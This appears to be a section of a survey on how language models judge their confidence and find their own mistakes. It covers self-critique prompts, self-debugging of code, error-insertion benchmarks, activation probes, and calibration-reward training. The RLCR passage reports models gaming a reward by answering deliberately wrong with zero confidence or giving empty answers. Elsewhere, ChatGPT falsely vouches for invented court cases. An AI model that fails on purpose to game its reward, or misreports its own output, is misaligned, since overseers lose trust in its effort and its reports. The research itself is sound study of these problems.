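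So the model held on to an answer it could see, but it was far from immovable. An ideal reasoner would weigh its own confidence against the adviser's accuracy. If it starts with 80% confidence and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other option, its confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

and it should keep its answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that the models they tested, which also included GPT-4o and o1-preview, departed from this rule by giving opposing advice far more weight than agreeing advice. They measured confidence by token probability, so stated confidence might behave differently.

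These results give a reason to expect justification and criticism to have different effects. A justification keeps the model's own answer visible to it and usually contains no argument against that answer. Criticism introduces opposition, and the models in the advice experiment reacted strongly to opposition, perhaps too strongly. But that opposition came from outside the model, while a model that criticises its own answer first has to think of an objection.

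### Looking for flaws instead of reasons

Mei and colleagues, who also tested how reasoning effort affects confidence, ran the most direct experiment on criticism. As in the splash piece example, a model answered a question, and a second session of the same model then read the reasoning and rated the answer. The second session had no record of the first, and its prompt attributed the reasoning to "the first model". Any bias the model has towards answers given in its own turn should therefore have been weaker than in an ordinary conversation.

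They compared three prompts for the second session. With the neutral prompt, the model had to think about the reasoning and give its confidence in the answer. With the second, it had to identify flaws in the reasoning first. With the third, it also had to identify flaws, but the prompt left out the confidence stated in the first session, so the model could not simply stay close to that number. The table shows how ECE changed from the first session to the second, averaged over o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

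| Prompt for the second session | GPQA | StrategyQA | SimpleQA | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Fell | Fell | Rose | Rose marginally |
| Find flaws | Fell | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| Find flaws, earlier confidence removed | Fell | Rose slightly | Fell | Fell |

The average improvement therefore came from asking for flaws, since rereading alone was not enough. Calibration improved for o3-mini and R1, most of all on SimpleQA with the two prompts that asked for flaws, but it worsened for Claude, especially on StrategyQA and SimpleQA. The share of Claude's ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled, while the share in almost every range below 80% fell.

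One of Mei and colleagues' examples, a chemistry question from GPQA, shows how the split can come about. The question asks for the products of two reactions, and the right option is D. Claude chose A and o3-mini chose C, both with high confidence:

| Stage | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 95% | 90% |
| Neutral prompt | 95% | 95% |
| Find flaws | 75% | 95% |
| Find flaws, earlier confidence removed | 80% | 95% |

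Claude got the first product right. For the second, it reasoned that the product must have "hexahydro" in its name because the starting compound did, but the product in option D is a "tetrahydro" compound. All three of Claude's reviews approved this reasoning, and two reported no significant flaws. A fresh session removes the record of having given the answer but not the false belief that led to the error, so the same step looks sound on a second reading. R1 made the same mistake and also failed to find it when prompted to look for flaws.

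o3-mini lowered its confidence without finding its error. Its review complained that the reasoning skipped details of the mechanism and didn't fully explain why one product was more likely than another, but still called the answer plausible. A reviewer could make the same complaint about many short solutions that are correct. The splash piece review was more specific, because it identified the date as a guess.

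This matters because Mei and colleagues reported calibration errors for the second session but no measure of discrimination. The models got most SimpleQA questions wrong, so a prompt that made them less confident about everything would reduce ECE there. On StrategyQA, where they were usually right, the same prompt could make them underconfident, and Mei and colleagues attribute the slight rise in ECE in the table to underconfidence. A general loss of confidence explains this pattern at least as well as the discovery of particular errors does. People who wrote a reason against their answer also became better calibrated without clearly becoming better at identifying their mistakes.

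None of the three prompts asked the model to defend its answer, so the experiment compares criticism with neutral review, not with justification. Neutral review is probably closer to justification than criticism is, since o3-mini and Claude both responded to the neutral prompt by restating the argument and endorsing it. If neutral review made calibration slightly worse on average, there is little reason to expect that asking for an outright defence would improve it.

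### Explaining an error after being told of it

A model can also explain an answer after learning that it was wrong. The error no longer needs detecting, but the explanation might indicate how well the model understands its own weaknesses. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested this with three short handwritten answers to a college exam question, "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The writers were 17, 28 and 45 years old. The youngest had written the most formal and cautious answer, and the oldest had joked about hockey tickets.

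Six models matched the answers to the writers' ages and genders and gave their confidence in each match. Lee then told them the right matches and asked what had led to their original choices. To measure self-criticism, she counted the explanations that contained "stereotyping" or a related word. The accuracy and confidence figures in the table come from sessions that gave the models no background on the texts. Random matching in those sessions would be right a third of the time. The last column also covers sessions with two other prompts.

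| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Explanations that mention stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping far more often than any other model, but it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence. In some explanations, it acknowledged treating an enthusiasm for sport and a grammatical slip as signs of a teenage writer. GPT-4o had almost the same accuracy and confidence but hardly ever mentioned stereotyping. A user who took self-criticism as a sign of good judgement would have badly overestimated DeepSeek.

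Lee concludes that the quality of a model's self-diagnosis does not track the quality of its judgement. This conclusion is too general for the data because it depends on DeepSeek. Among the other five models, the three most accurate mentioned stereotyping in 14% to 19% of their explanations, and the two least accurate in 2% to 4%. Counting words is also a crude measure, since it picks up a model's habits of phrasing. DeepSeek opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user, which no other model did.

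The experiment also can't show whether explaining an error prevents the next one, because each session ended with the explanation and the models carried no memory between sessions. A test would need to give the model new texts to match in the same conversation. The closest evidence in Lee's data comes from sessions in which the prompt told the models in advance that writers may adapt their style to their audience. With this hint, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63% to 84%, but DeepSeek's went from 23% to 18%, a change small enough to be chance. So DeepSeek could describe the problem afterwards but did not benefit from a warning about something closely related. However, the warning came from the user, and a diagnosis written by the model itself might have worked differently.

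Lee calls the work a case study, and three texts can't support more than that. She chose them because they go against the usual link between formal writing and age, so a model that relied on that link would do badly on them but might do well on more typical texts. The signed originals have also been lost, so nobody can now check the writers' ages against them.

### Whether an explanation has to describe the mechanism

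Lee suggests reading a model's explanation of its error as plausible text, and not as a record of how the model reached its answer. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that it can't be anything else. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A model produces an explanation in the same way as an answer, by predicting one token after another.
2. An explanation of how the model reached its answer would have to draw on facts about that process, such as the training data, the model's parameters or its activations.
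3. The model has no access to these facts while it writes the explanation.
4. The explanation therefore cannot reflect the process that produced the answer.

Sarkar argues that this applies even when the user asks for the answer and the explanation in one prompt. He proposes calling such texts "exoplanations" because they are outside the process they are supposed to describe.

The third premise is too strong. When a model writes about an answer in the same conversation, it draws on activations from processing that answer, and Kumaran and colleagues found that these include an estimate of confidence. But their results also support part of Sarkar's case, because the activations from which the model picked the first word of its answer had no detectable effect on its stated confidence. A model may therefore be able to report how good its answer seems, but little about how it reached that answer.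 Sarkar's argument is about reports of how an answer was reached, so it leaves open whether asking for an explanation can improve calibration.

The main reply to Sarkar is that an unfaithful explanation can still be useful evidence, as in the splash piece example. What matters is whether explanations of right answers tend to differ from explanations of wrong ones. For any feature $e$ of an explanation, such as a visible flaw,

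$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid e)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid e)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(e \mid \text{right})}{P(e \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a reviewer finds a flaw in 20% of its explanations for right answers and 60% of those for wrong ones. An answer is then right only a third of the time if the reviewer finds a flaw in its explanation, and 75% of the time if not. The review is informative only if the reviewer finds flaws at different rates for right and wrong answers. A reviewer that criticises every explanation therefore provides no information about which answers to doubt.

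Sarkar thinks these texts can still help people evaluate an answer. He suggests that a system asked to explain itself should first state that it can't, then offer arguments for and against its answer. This proposal partly resembles the prompts for flaws, since both involve giving reasons against the answer.

His main example of harm involves two New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that the case was real and that legal databases contained it. The reply didn't describe how ChatGPT had produced the citation. It also gave the lawyer almost no information about whether the case existed, because ChatGPT might well have written the same thing about a genuine case. He could have found out by searching one of those databases.

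## Finding one's own mistakes

A low confidence rating signals that an answer may be wrong, but it doesn't locate the mistake or correct it. Programmers have long used a technique called rubber duck debugging, in which they explain their code line by line to a toy duck and often notice the bug while doing so. Code is convenient for testing this technique on language models because a computer can run a program and check the result.

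### Explaining a program to find the bug

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called Self-Debugging. The model writes a program, explains it in ordinary language, compares the explanation with the request, and judges whether the program is correct. If it judges the program incorrect, it revises the program and repeats the process, for up to ten rounds. The prompt includes a few worked examples for the model to imitate.

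One test, Spider, asks for database queries in SQL. For a question about countries with English and French as official languages, the model wrote a query that found every country with both languages, official or not. Its explanation correctly described what the query did. The word "official" appeared in the question but not in the explanation, so the model judged the query wrong and added the missing condition. Explaining helped here because it turned the code into a sentence that the model could compare with the question.

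Spider has no tests that a query must pass, but the experimenters ran each query and showed the model up to two rows of the result, so it had evidence beyond its own explanation. For example, a query that requires a single order to be both on the road and already shipped returns an empty table, which strongly suggests an error.

Codex, an OpenAI programming model, improved its accuracy from 81.3% to 84.1% when it explained its queries, with a 9% gain on the hardest questions. It gained nothing when it judged its queries without explaining them. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and StarCoder gained only 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points in total, of which explaining contributed at most 0.2. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 followed the worked examples less closely than Codex did.

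Two other tasks, translating C++ programs into Python and writing short Python programs from a description, come with unit tests, which pair sample inputs with the correct outputs. With these tests, the experimenters could separate the effect of explaining a program from the effect of running it. The table gives the share of correct programs.

| Task and model | First attempt | Judges its program | Explains, then judges | Sees test results | Sees test results and explains |
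|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, Codex | 80.4% | 83.4% | 83.9% | 91.6% | 92.5% |
| Translation, GPT-3.5 | 89.1% | 89.1% | 89.1% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Translation, GPT-4 | 77.3% | 78.2% | 78.0% | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Writing Python, Codex | 61.4% | 57.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| Writing Python, GPT-3.5 | 67.6% | 68.2% | 68.2% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Writing Python, GPT-4 | 72.8% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 80.4% |

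Explaining changed accuracy by 2 points or less in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The exception was Codex writing Python without test results, where judging alone had made its programs worse. Test results added between 3.6 and 11.8 points over judging alone. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to be overconfident in their first attempts without test results.

The translation results with tests also provide little evidence about finding errors. The model saw every test used to grade its programs, and the experimenters sent back only programs that had failed at least one. The model therefore never had to work out whether a program was wrong, and it had no chance to break a correct one.

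### What running the code adds

In *Debug like a Human*, Zhong, Wang and Shang (2024) reproduced Self-Debugging and compared it with their own debugger, which runs the program on a failed test, records the variables' values after each block of code, and prompts the model to identify the faulty block. Both methods started from the same programs and used the same visible tests.

GPT-3.5 solved 73.8% of HumanEval's 164 short programming problems at first, 81.1% after explaining its programs and 82.9% after seeing the recorded values. Across three models and three sets of problems, accuracy was 0.2 to 2.5 percentage points higher with the recorded values than with line-by-line explanation.

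A fair part of what explaining appears to add may come from having several attempts and a reliable sign of which one to keep. Explaining did almost as well as watching the program run, but both methods also had a test that told them when to stop. To see how much could be gained without explanation, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write new programs until one passed the visible test. Accuracy stopped rising after two or three rounds, and Self-Debugging levelled off in much the same way. Accuracy with the recorded values kept rising after that and was highest after ten rounds.

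Zhong and colleagues suggest that self-explanation improves the model's understanding of the task but doesn't connect that understanding to the particular code. Models also make mistakes when they work out a variable's value without running the code. An explanation can then describe what the program was meant to do without revealing the bug.

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, studied self-debugging without a reliable sign of whether the program was correct. Each model wrote ten tests for its own program, including the outputs it expected, and revised the program if it failed any. The table shows accuracy after two rounds of revision on HumanEval+, which grades the HumanEval problems more strictly. In the last column, the model saw values recorded during a run but not whether the program had passed.

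| Model | First attempt | Correct tests | Its own tests | Recorded values, no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% | 82.3% |

All four models did better with correct tests but worse with tests they wrote themselves. About 41% of GPT-4o's sets of tests contained at least one wrong expected output, while only 12% of its programs were wrong. So when a program failed, the error was more often in the test than in the program, and the model tried to fix code that already worked. On harder competition problems, where more of the first programs were wrong, GPT-4o did gain about 3 points when it was told only that its program had failed.

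The last column is this experiment's best measure of whether a model can spot its own bugs, because the model received no sign that there was one. The changes range from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 0.6. On the competition problems, all four models gained, but by no more than 1.6 points.

### Self-correction without outside help

Outside programming, a model often can't check its answer by running code. Huang and colleagues tested models in that situation in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). A model answered a question, criticised its answer and then revised it, without any hints about what might be wrong. According to Silver, Sun and colleagues in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), the models often did worse after revising their answers.

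Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, note that some of the gains that earlier papers reported from self-correction came from oracle labels, meaning that the procedure used the right answers to guide the correction. This can raise accuracy even when the model detects none of its own mistakes. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 four-option questions right, and the experimenter asks for another answer only where the first was wrong. If the model picks at random from the other three options, it will fix about 13 of its 40 errors, raising its accuracy to about 73%.

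In *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them Given the Error Location*, also from 2023, Tyen and colleagues separated finding an error from fixing it. If the conclusion in the title holds generally, a model fails at self-correction mainly because it doesn't find the faulty step. It might lack the knowledge to see that the step is wrong, or it might have the knowledge and not use it.

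### The same error in the user's words and in the model's

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, devised a way to tell these apart. He took a question and a wrong answer, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, and put the wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's own output. The model then continued from there. If it corrects the user's error but not its own, it must have had the knowledge to correct both. His measure of the difference is

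$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right in the end} \mid \text{error in the model's output})}{P(\text{right in the end} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

A value of 0 means that the model does equally well in both cases, and 1 means that it never recovers from an error in its own output. (Tsui sets the value to 0 if the model never corrects the user's error either.)

He tested 14 open non-reasoning models. The table gives the average share of questions they got right in the end. For the last column, he added "Wait" after the error in the model's output.

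| Questions and errors | In the user's message | In the model's output | In the model's output, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions, simple wrong answers | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics, inserted reasoning errors | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics, errors from other models' solutions | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

For the school problems, these averages give a blind spot of 1 − 0.183/0.881, or about 79%. The average blind spot over all models and question sets was 64.5%. Newer commercial models also had one. Claude Sonnet 4 got 99.7% of the trivial questions right when the error was the user's, but only 42.7% when the error was in its own output.

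The models' tendency to overrate answers labelled as their own probably contributes to this. But a model also has to reply to a user's message, whereas after "The answer is 3" in its own output it can stop, as it does in Tsui's example. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the effect of whose error it is from the effect of where in the conversation it appears. Adding "Wait", a word normally followed by some sort of reconsideration, makes stopping awkward, and it reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

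Tsui found evidence for both explanations inside two small models. He computed the average difference in activations between errors in the model's output and the same errors in the user's message, then shifted the activations towards those for the user's message. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while shifts in a random direction had no effect, so the label does matter. But adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it must work in some other way.

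Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the result for "Wait" doesn't show how often adding it would make a model abandon a correct answer. This matters because users don't know in advance which answers are wrong and would have to add "Wait" to the correct ones too.

The errors were also not the models' own. No ordinary model would write that 1 + 1 is 3, so the knowledge needed to reject it is almost always present. For a more realistic test, Tsui collected mistakes that three models of seven to eight billion parameters had actually made and left uncorrected, then presented them to the same models as the user's mistakes. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on how many natural errors the models had the knowledge to catch. The remaining 90% or so are ambiguous, but they make it hard to believe that the models' blindness to their own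 output explains most of their ordinary mistakes.

### Recovering in the middle of a solution

Silver and colleagues also inserted errors into models' output. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem. Another model then changed a detail, such as an operator or a decimal point, and the original model continued as if it had written the altered text. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime. The altered solution used 1.5, but Llama 3.3 70B then wrote that the rate in the problem was 1.2 and used that figure in its calculation.

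On the school mathematics test GSM8K, the models did as follows:

| Model | Undisturbed | After an error in its own solution |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning model) | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning model) | 96.4% | 89.3% |

The five ordinary models averaged 23%, not far from the 18% that Tsui's models reached on altered solutions to problems from the same test. The two papers differ mainly in emphasis. Silver and colleagues stress that ordinary models can correct themselves without a prompt, while Tsui stresses how seldom they do.

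The models probably didn't fail because they lacked knowledge, since they solved around nine in ten of these problems when no step was altered. The problem itself usually contained the evidence that the altered step was wrong. Ordinary models mostly continued from the wrong figure without going back to check it.

Reasoning models check their earlier work far more often, and Tsui likewise found that their blind spot was small or even negative. He attributes the difference largely to training data. In several standard collections of example conversations, the typical example contains no "Wait", "But", "Hmm" or similar correction word, whereas the typical example written by a reasoning model contains dozens. The habit of checking can be fragile, though. When QwQ had to continue an altered solution begun by another model, its accuracy fell from 66.4% to 24.0%. It seems to have copied that solution's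 plainer style and stopped checking. R1 scored 87.0% in the same situation.

### What activations reveal about errors

If a model's activations indicate that an answer is wrong before the model has written anything about it, explanation may be an indirect way to find errors. To test this, Sun and colleagues gave the small model Gemma 2 2B additions such as 327 + 471 and recorded its activations at the equals sign, just before the answer. They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that take activations as input, to predict whether the first digit of the model's answer would be right.

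Most of the probes were more than 90% accurate on a set where half of the answers were wrong. Other probes predicted the right digit about as accurately, even on sums that the model got wrong. These probes could predict the sum only from the late layers, although the numbers to be added were readable in the early ones, which is evidence that the probes had not simply learned to add. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that the model holds partial and noisy information about the right result and sometimes fails to turn it into an answer.

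Probes trained on plain sums also worked inside a chain of thought, with about 85% accuracy. The experimenters used one to check 685 steps in solutions to word problems. It flagged 200, of which 178 were wrong. After each flagged step, they added a sentence such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the calculation.

This is close to the situation in which Tyen and colleagues found that models can correct their errors, because the exact step to redo was already identified. Yet the model fixed at most 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%), and it fixed fewer when the instructions were more strongly worded or more detailed. With most wordings, all 22 correct steps remained correct, so the procedure did little harm.

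In this case, the probe found the error easily, but that did little to help the model. Sun and colleagues used a very small model, which may explain much of this. The prompt also repeated the equation up to the equals sign, so the model again had to produce the sum in a single step, which had just failed. It might have done better if it had added the digits one column at a time.

### Which errors a model admits

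*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the confidence estimate that Gemma 3 27B stores at the line break after its answer also determines how the model responds to its mistakes. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence. It then saw each answer again, said whether the answer was correct, and gave a second one. It wrote no explanation at any stage.

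Gemma got 75.5% of answers right on its first attempt and 79.2% on its second, so it can correct some factual errors without help. It always gave its most probable answer, so the improvement didn't come from random sampling. When it checked its answers, it marked 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones as correct. It therefore missed most of its errors, but more than four in five of the answers it marked as wrong were wrong.

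Among the model's wrong answers, its stated confidence helped predict which errors it would admit, with an AUROC of 0.74. Token probability did no better than chance. The model's activations at the line break, before the request to check, predicted these admissions much better, with an AUROC of 0.89 or 0.96 depending on the analysis.

Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has more information about its own accuracy than its output shows. That reading goes a little too far, because among wrong answers, the probe predicts whether Gemma will *call* an answer wrong, which isn't the same as detecting that it is wrong. The errors that Gemma endorsed mostly had activations that already resembled those of an answer it would accept. For these errors, there is no sign of hidden uncertainty that an explanation might have brought out.

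Among wrong answers that Gemma changed, the activations also weakly predicted which new answers would be right, with an AUROC of 0.61. The best combination of stated confidence and token probabilities was no better than guessing.

### Missing knowledge, failure to look and failure to repair

In the trivia experiment, Gemma labeled about 32 of every 100 of its wrong answers as wrong and the other 68 as correct. It then changed 31 of the 32 and 18 of the 68. Between 28% and 40% of these changes produced a right answer, so it fixed roughly 14 to 20 of the original 100 errors. About 50 answers stayed the same, and about 30 became different wrong answers.

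The experiment required Gemma to review every answer, so failure to look can't explain much of this. The larger loss came from wrong answers that still seemed right to Gemma when it reviewed them, which is a problem of knowledge. The next obstacle was correcting the errors it caught, since a model can reject an answer without being able to recall the right one, as in the splash piece example.

With inserted errors, by contrast, ordinary models mostly failed because they did not check for mistakes. Their replies to users showed that they had the necessary knowledge, and they could make the repair once prompted by "Wait". Reasoning models have largely overcome this obstacle, at least on school mathematics, so it probably matters less for newer systems than Tsui's average of 64.5% suggests.

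Asking for an explanation mainly helps when a model would otherwise not check its answer. It makes the model go over the answer again and put it into words that can be compared with the request. An explanation can't provide a fact that the model never learned, but running a program or searching a database can. Explanation suited the query about official languages and the sum with the wrong overtime rate because the question already contained the evidence against the answer.

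## Training models to state their confidence and report their faults

Most of the experiments so far changed what an already trained model had to write. Developers can also change the model itself during training, by rewarding it for stating its confidence accurately or reporting its faults honestly. Many of these methods also have the model write about its doubts, so an improvement could come from the writing, the reward or both. Where experimenters have tested the two separately, the reward has usually had the larger effect.

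### A reward for accurate confidence

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model answers a question several times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A right answer typically earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, regardless of how confident the model is.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for inaccurate confidence. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer, and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

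$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

The penalty is the Brier score of a single answer. With 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it reports 90%, it can expect 0.6 × 0.99 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.27. If it reports 60%, it can expect 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. For any chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

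The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right, so the model can't do better by stating any other figure. The remaining term, $p^2$, grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

This reward also favours discrimination. Models B and C in the ten-question example both got six answers right, but Model B would receive an average reward of 0.44 per answer and Model C 0.36, because Model B assigned low confidence to most of its errors.

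### Penalties that reward wrong answers

A logarithmic penalty also makes the true probability the best figure to state for any given answer. It subtracts $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, so it grows without limit as a model becomes more confident in an error. But it can make a deliberately wrong answer pay. If the model honestly reports 60%, its expected reward is

$$0.6 + 0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx -0.07$$

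The model could instead give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state zero confidence, and earn exactly 0. This earns more than an honest attempt whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Under the squared penalty, deliberate failure also earns 0, but an honest attempt with probability $p$ of being right earns $p^2$ on average, which is never less.

Damani and colleagues saw this happen in a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong, and state zero confidence. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty learned to answer −1 nearly every time, which gave it zero accuracy and perfect calibration. The model trained with the squared penalty kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02.

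The same penalty did not cause a collapse on real questions, though accuracy was slightly lower than with the squared penalty (59.5% against 62.1%). Damani and colleagues think the outcome depends on the data and the model's size. The instructions may also matter, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes tries, and the guessing game explicitly offered the invalid answer.

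The reward for right answers was essential. When Damani and colleagues used the squared penalty alone to further train a model that had already learned to answer questions, it began to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. They prevented this by applying the penalty only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy then stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, so the model closely resembled Model C.

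### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B. Damani and colleagues trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the information it needed. In a separate run, they trained it on 15,000 mathematics problems. Each cell gives the result of ordinary reinforcement learning first, then that of RLCR.

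| Training questions | Test questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |

Accuracy was similar under both rewards, so it can't explain the large drops in ECE. AUROC also rose every time, so RLCR did more than lower the model's confidence uniformly. But an ECE above 0.2 on unfamiliar questions is still poor, and Damani and colleagues found that the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

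Damani and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration, although on HotpotQA itself it lowered ECE from 0.53 to 0.37, because accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence rose from about 93% to 100%. The harm is clearer on the six other datasets, where accuracy barely changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. A model this confident can still look well calibrated on an easy test such as CommonsenseQA, where all the versions got about 90% right and near-certainty was therefore roughly correct.

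Training with RLCR on HotpotQA lowered ECE on that benchmark from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B. AUROC reached only 0.58 for both models.

A developer could instead train a second model to judge the first one's answers. On HotpotQA this worked almost as well as RLCR, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. It did worse on the six other datasets, with an AUROC of 0.58. On mathematics, however, the second model separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did (0.78 against 0.67).

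### What the written analysis adds

RLCR changes both the reward and what the model writes. To separate the effects of these changes, Damani and colleagues tested the RLCR model without its analysis and had the ordinarily trained model write one.

| Training | Writes an analysis in the test | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| RLCR | No | 0.09 | 0.26 |
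| Ordinary | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Ordinary | No | 0.37 | 0.46 |

On HotpotQA, changing the reward lowered ECE by about 0.3, while the analysis lowered it by 0.03 to 0.06. On the other datasets, the reward lowered it by about 0.2 and the analysis by 0.05 to 0.07. The analysis therefore improves calibration, but asking an ordinarily trained model for one gives only a small part of the improvement that training does. The comparison does not include AUROC, so it does not show how much the analysis helps to identify errors.

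The RLCR model had written analyses throughout its training, which might have improved the calibration of its confidence even when it later skipped them. Finlay and colleagues applied the RLCR reward to models that gave their confidence straight after the answer, without a separate analysis. On mathematics problems, a model with 7 billion parameters had an ECE of 0.211 after ordinary training and 0.092 after training with the RLCR reward. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 0.162 and 0.029. The reward can therefore produce most of its improvement in calibration without the analysis.

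Damani and colleagues also tested whether the analyses contain information that the solutions lack. They trained separate models, called classifiers, to predict from a transcript whether its answer was right. One group read RLCR transcripts with the confidence figures removed, and another read the ordinary model's transcripts, which had no analyses. Small classifiers did better with the analyses, but those with 7 billion parameters did about equally well either way. A capable reader could apparently find most of the same warning signs in the solution itself. (The two sets of transcripts came from different models, so the analyses were not the only difference.)

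When the RLCR model wrote several analyses of the same fixed answer, its confidence usually changed little from one analysis to the next. Averaging the confidence estimates improved the Brier score only modestly. The model's confidence seems to depend more on the answer than on what each analysis mentions, or else the analyses mention much the same things.

The content of the analysis may matter more in mathematics, where the RLCR model's analyses were generic and often ignored the steps of the solution. Damani and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write more specific analyses of 500 solutions and trained the model to imitate them before starting RLCR. Accuracy stayed about the same and AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.78. This is the best sign in their work that a good analysis helps a model recognise its errors, though the imitation training could have changed the model in other ways. The training also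 had a side effect on questions outside mathematics, where the model often reasoned its way to the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

RLCR has the model state its confidence only once, after the answer. Finlay and colleagues' method, CALIBER, has the model state it both before the reasoning and after the answer. During training, the model attempts every question several times. The reward compares the confidence stated before the reasoning with the share of attempts that succeeded, and the confidence stated after the answer with whether that attempt succeeded.

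The researchers compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods, all trained on the same mathematics problems. In CoCA-lite, the model states its confidence only before reasoning. In DCPO-lite, it does so only after answering, and the target for its confidence is halfway between the group's success rate and the outcome of the attempt.

| Method | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
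|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| RLCR reward | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| CoCA-lite | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| DCPO-lite | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

For the 7B model, CALIBER's ECE was 52.5% below that of DCPO-lite, the best method with a single confidence. For the 30B model, CALIBER and CoCA-lite had nearly the same ECE, but CoCA-lite's confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Finlay and colleagues used the same test questions to choose which saved version of each model to report, so these figures slightly overstate every method's performance, and small differences in the table mean little.

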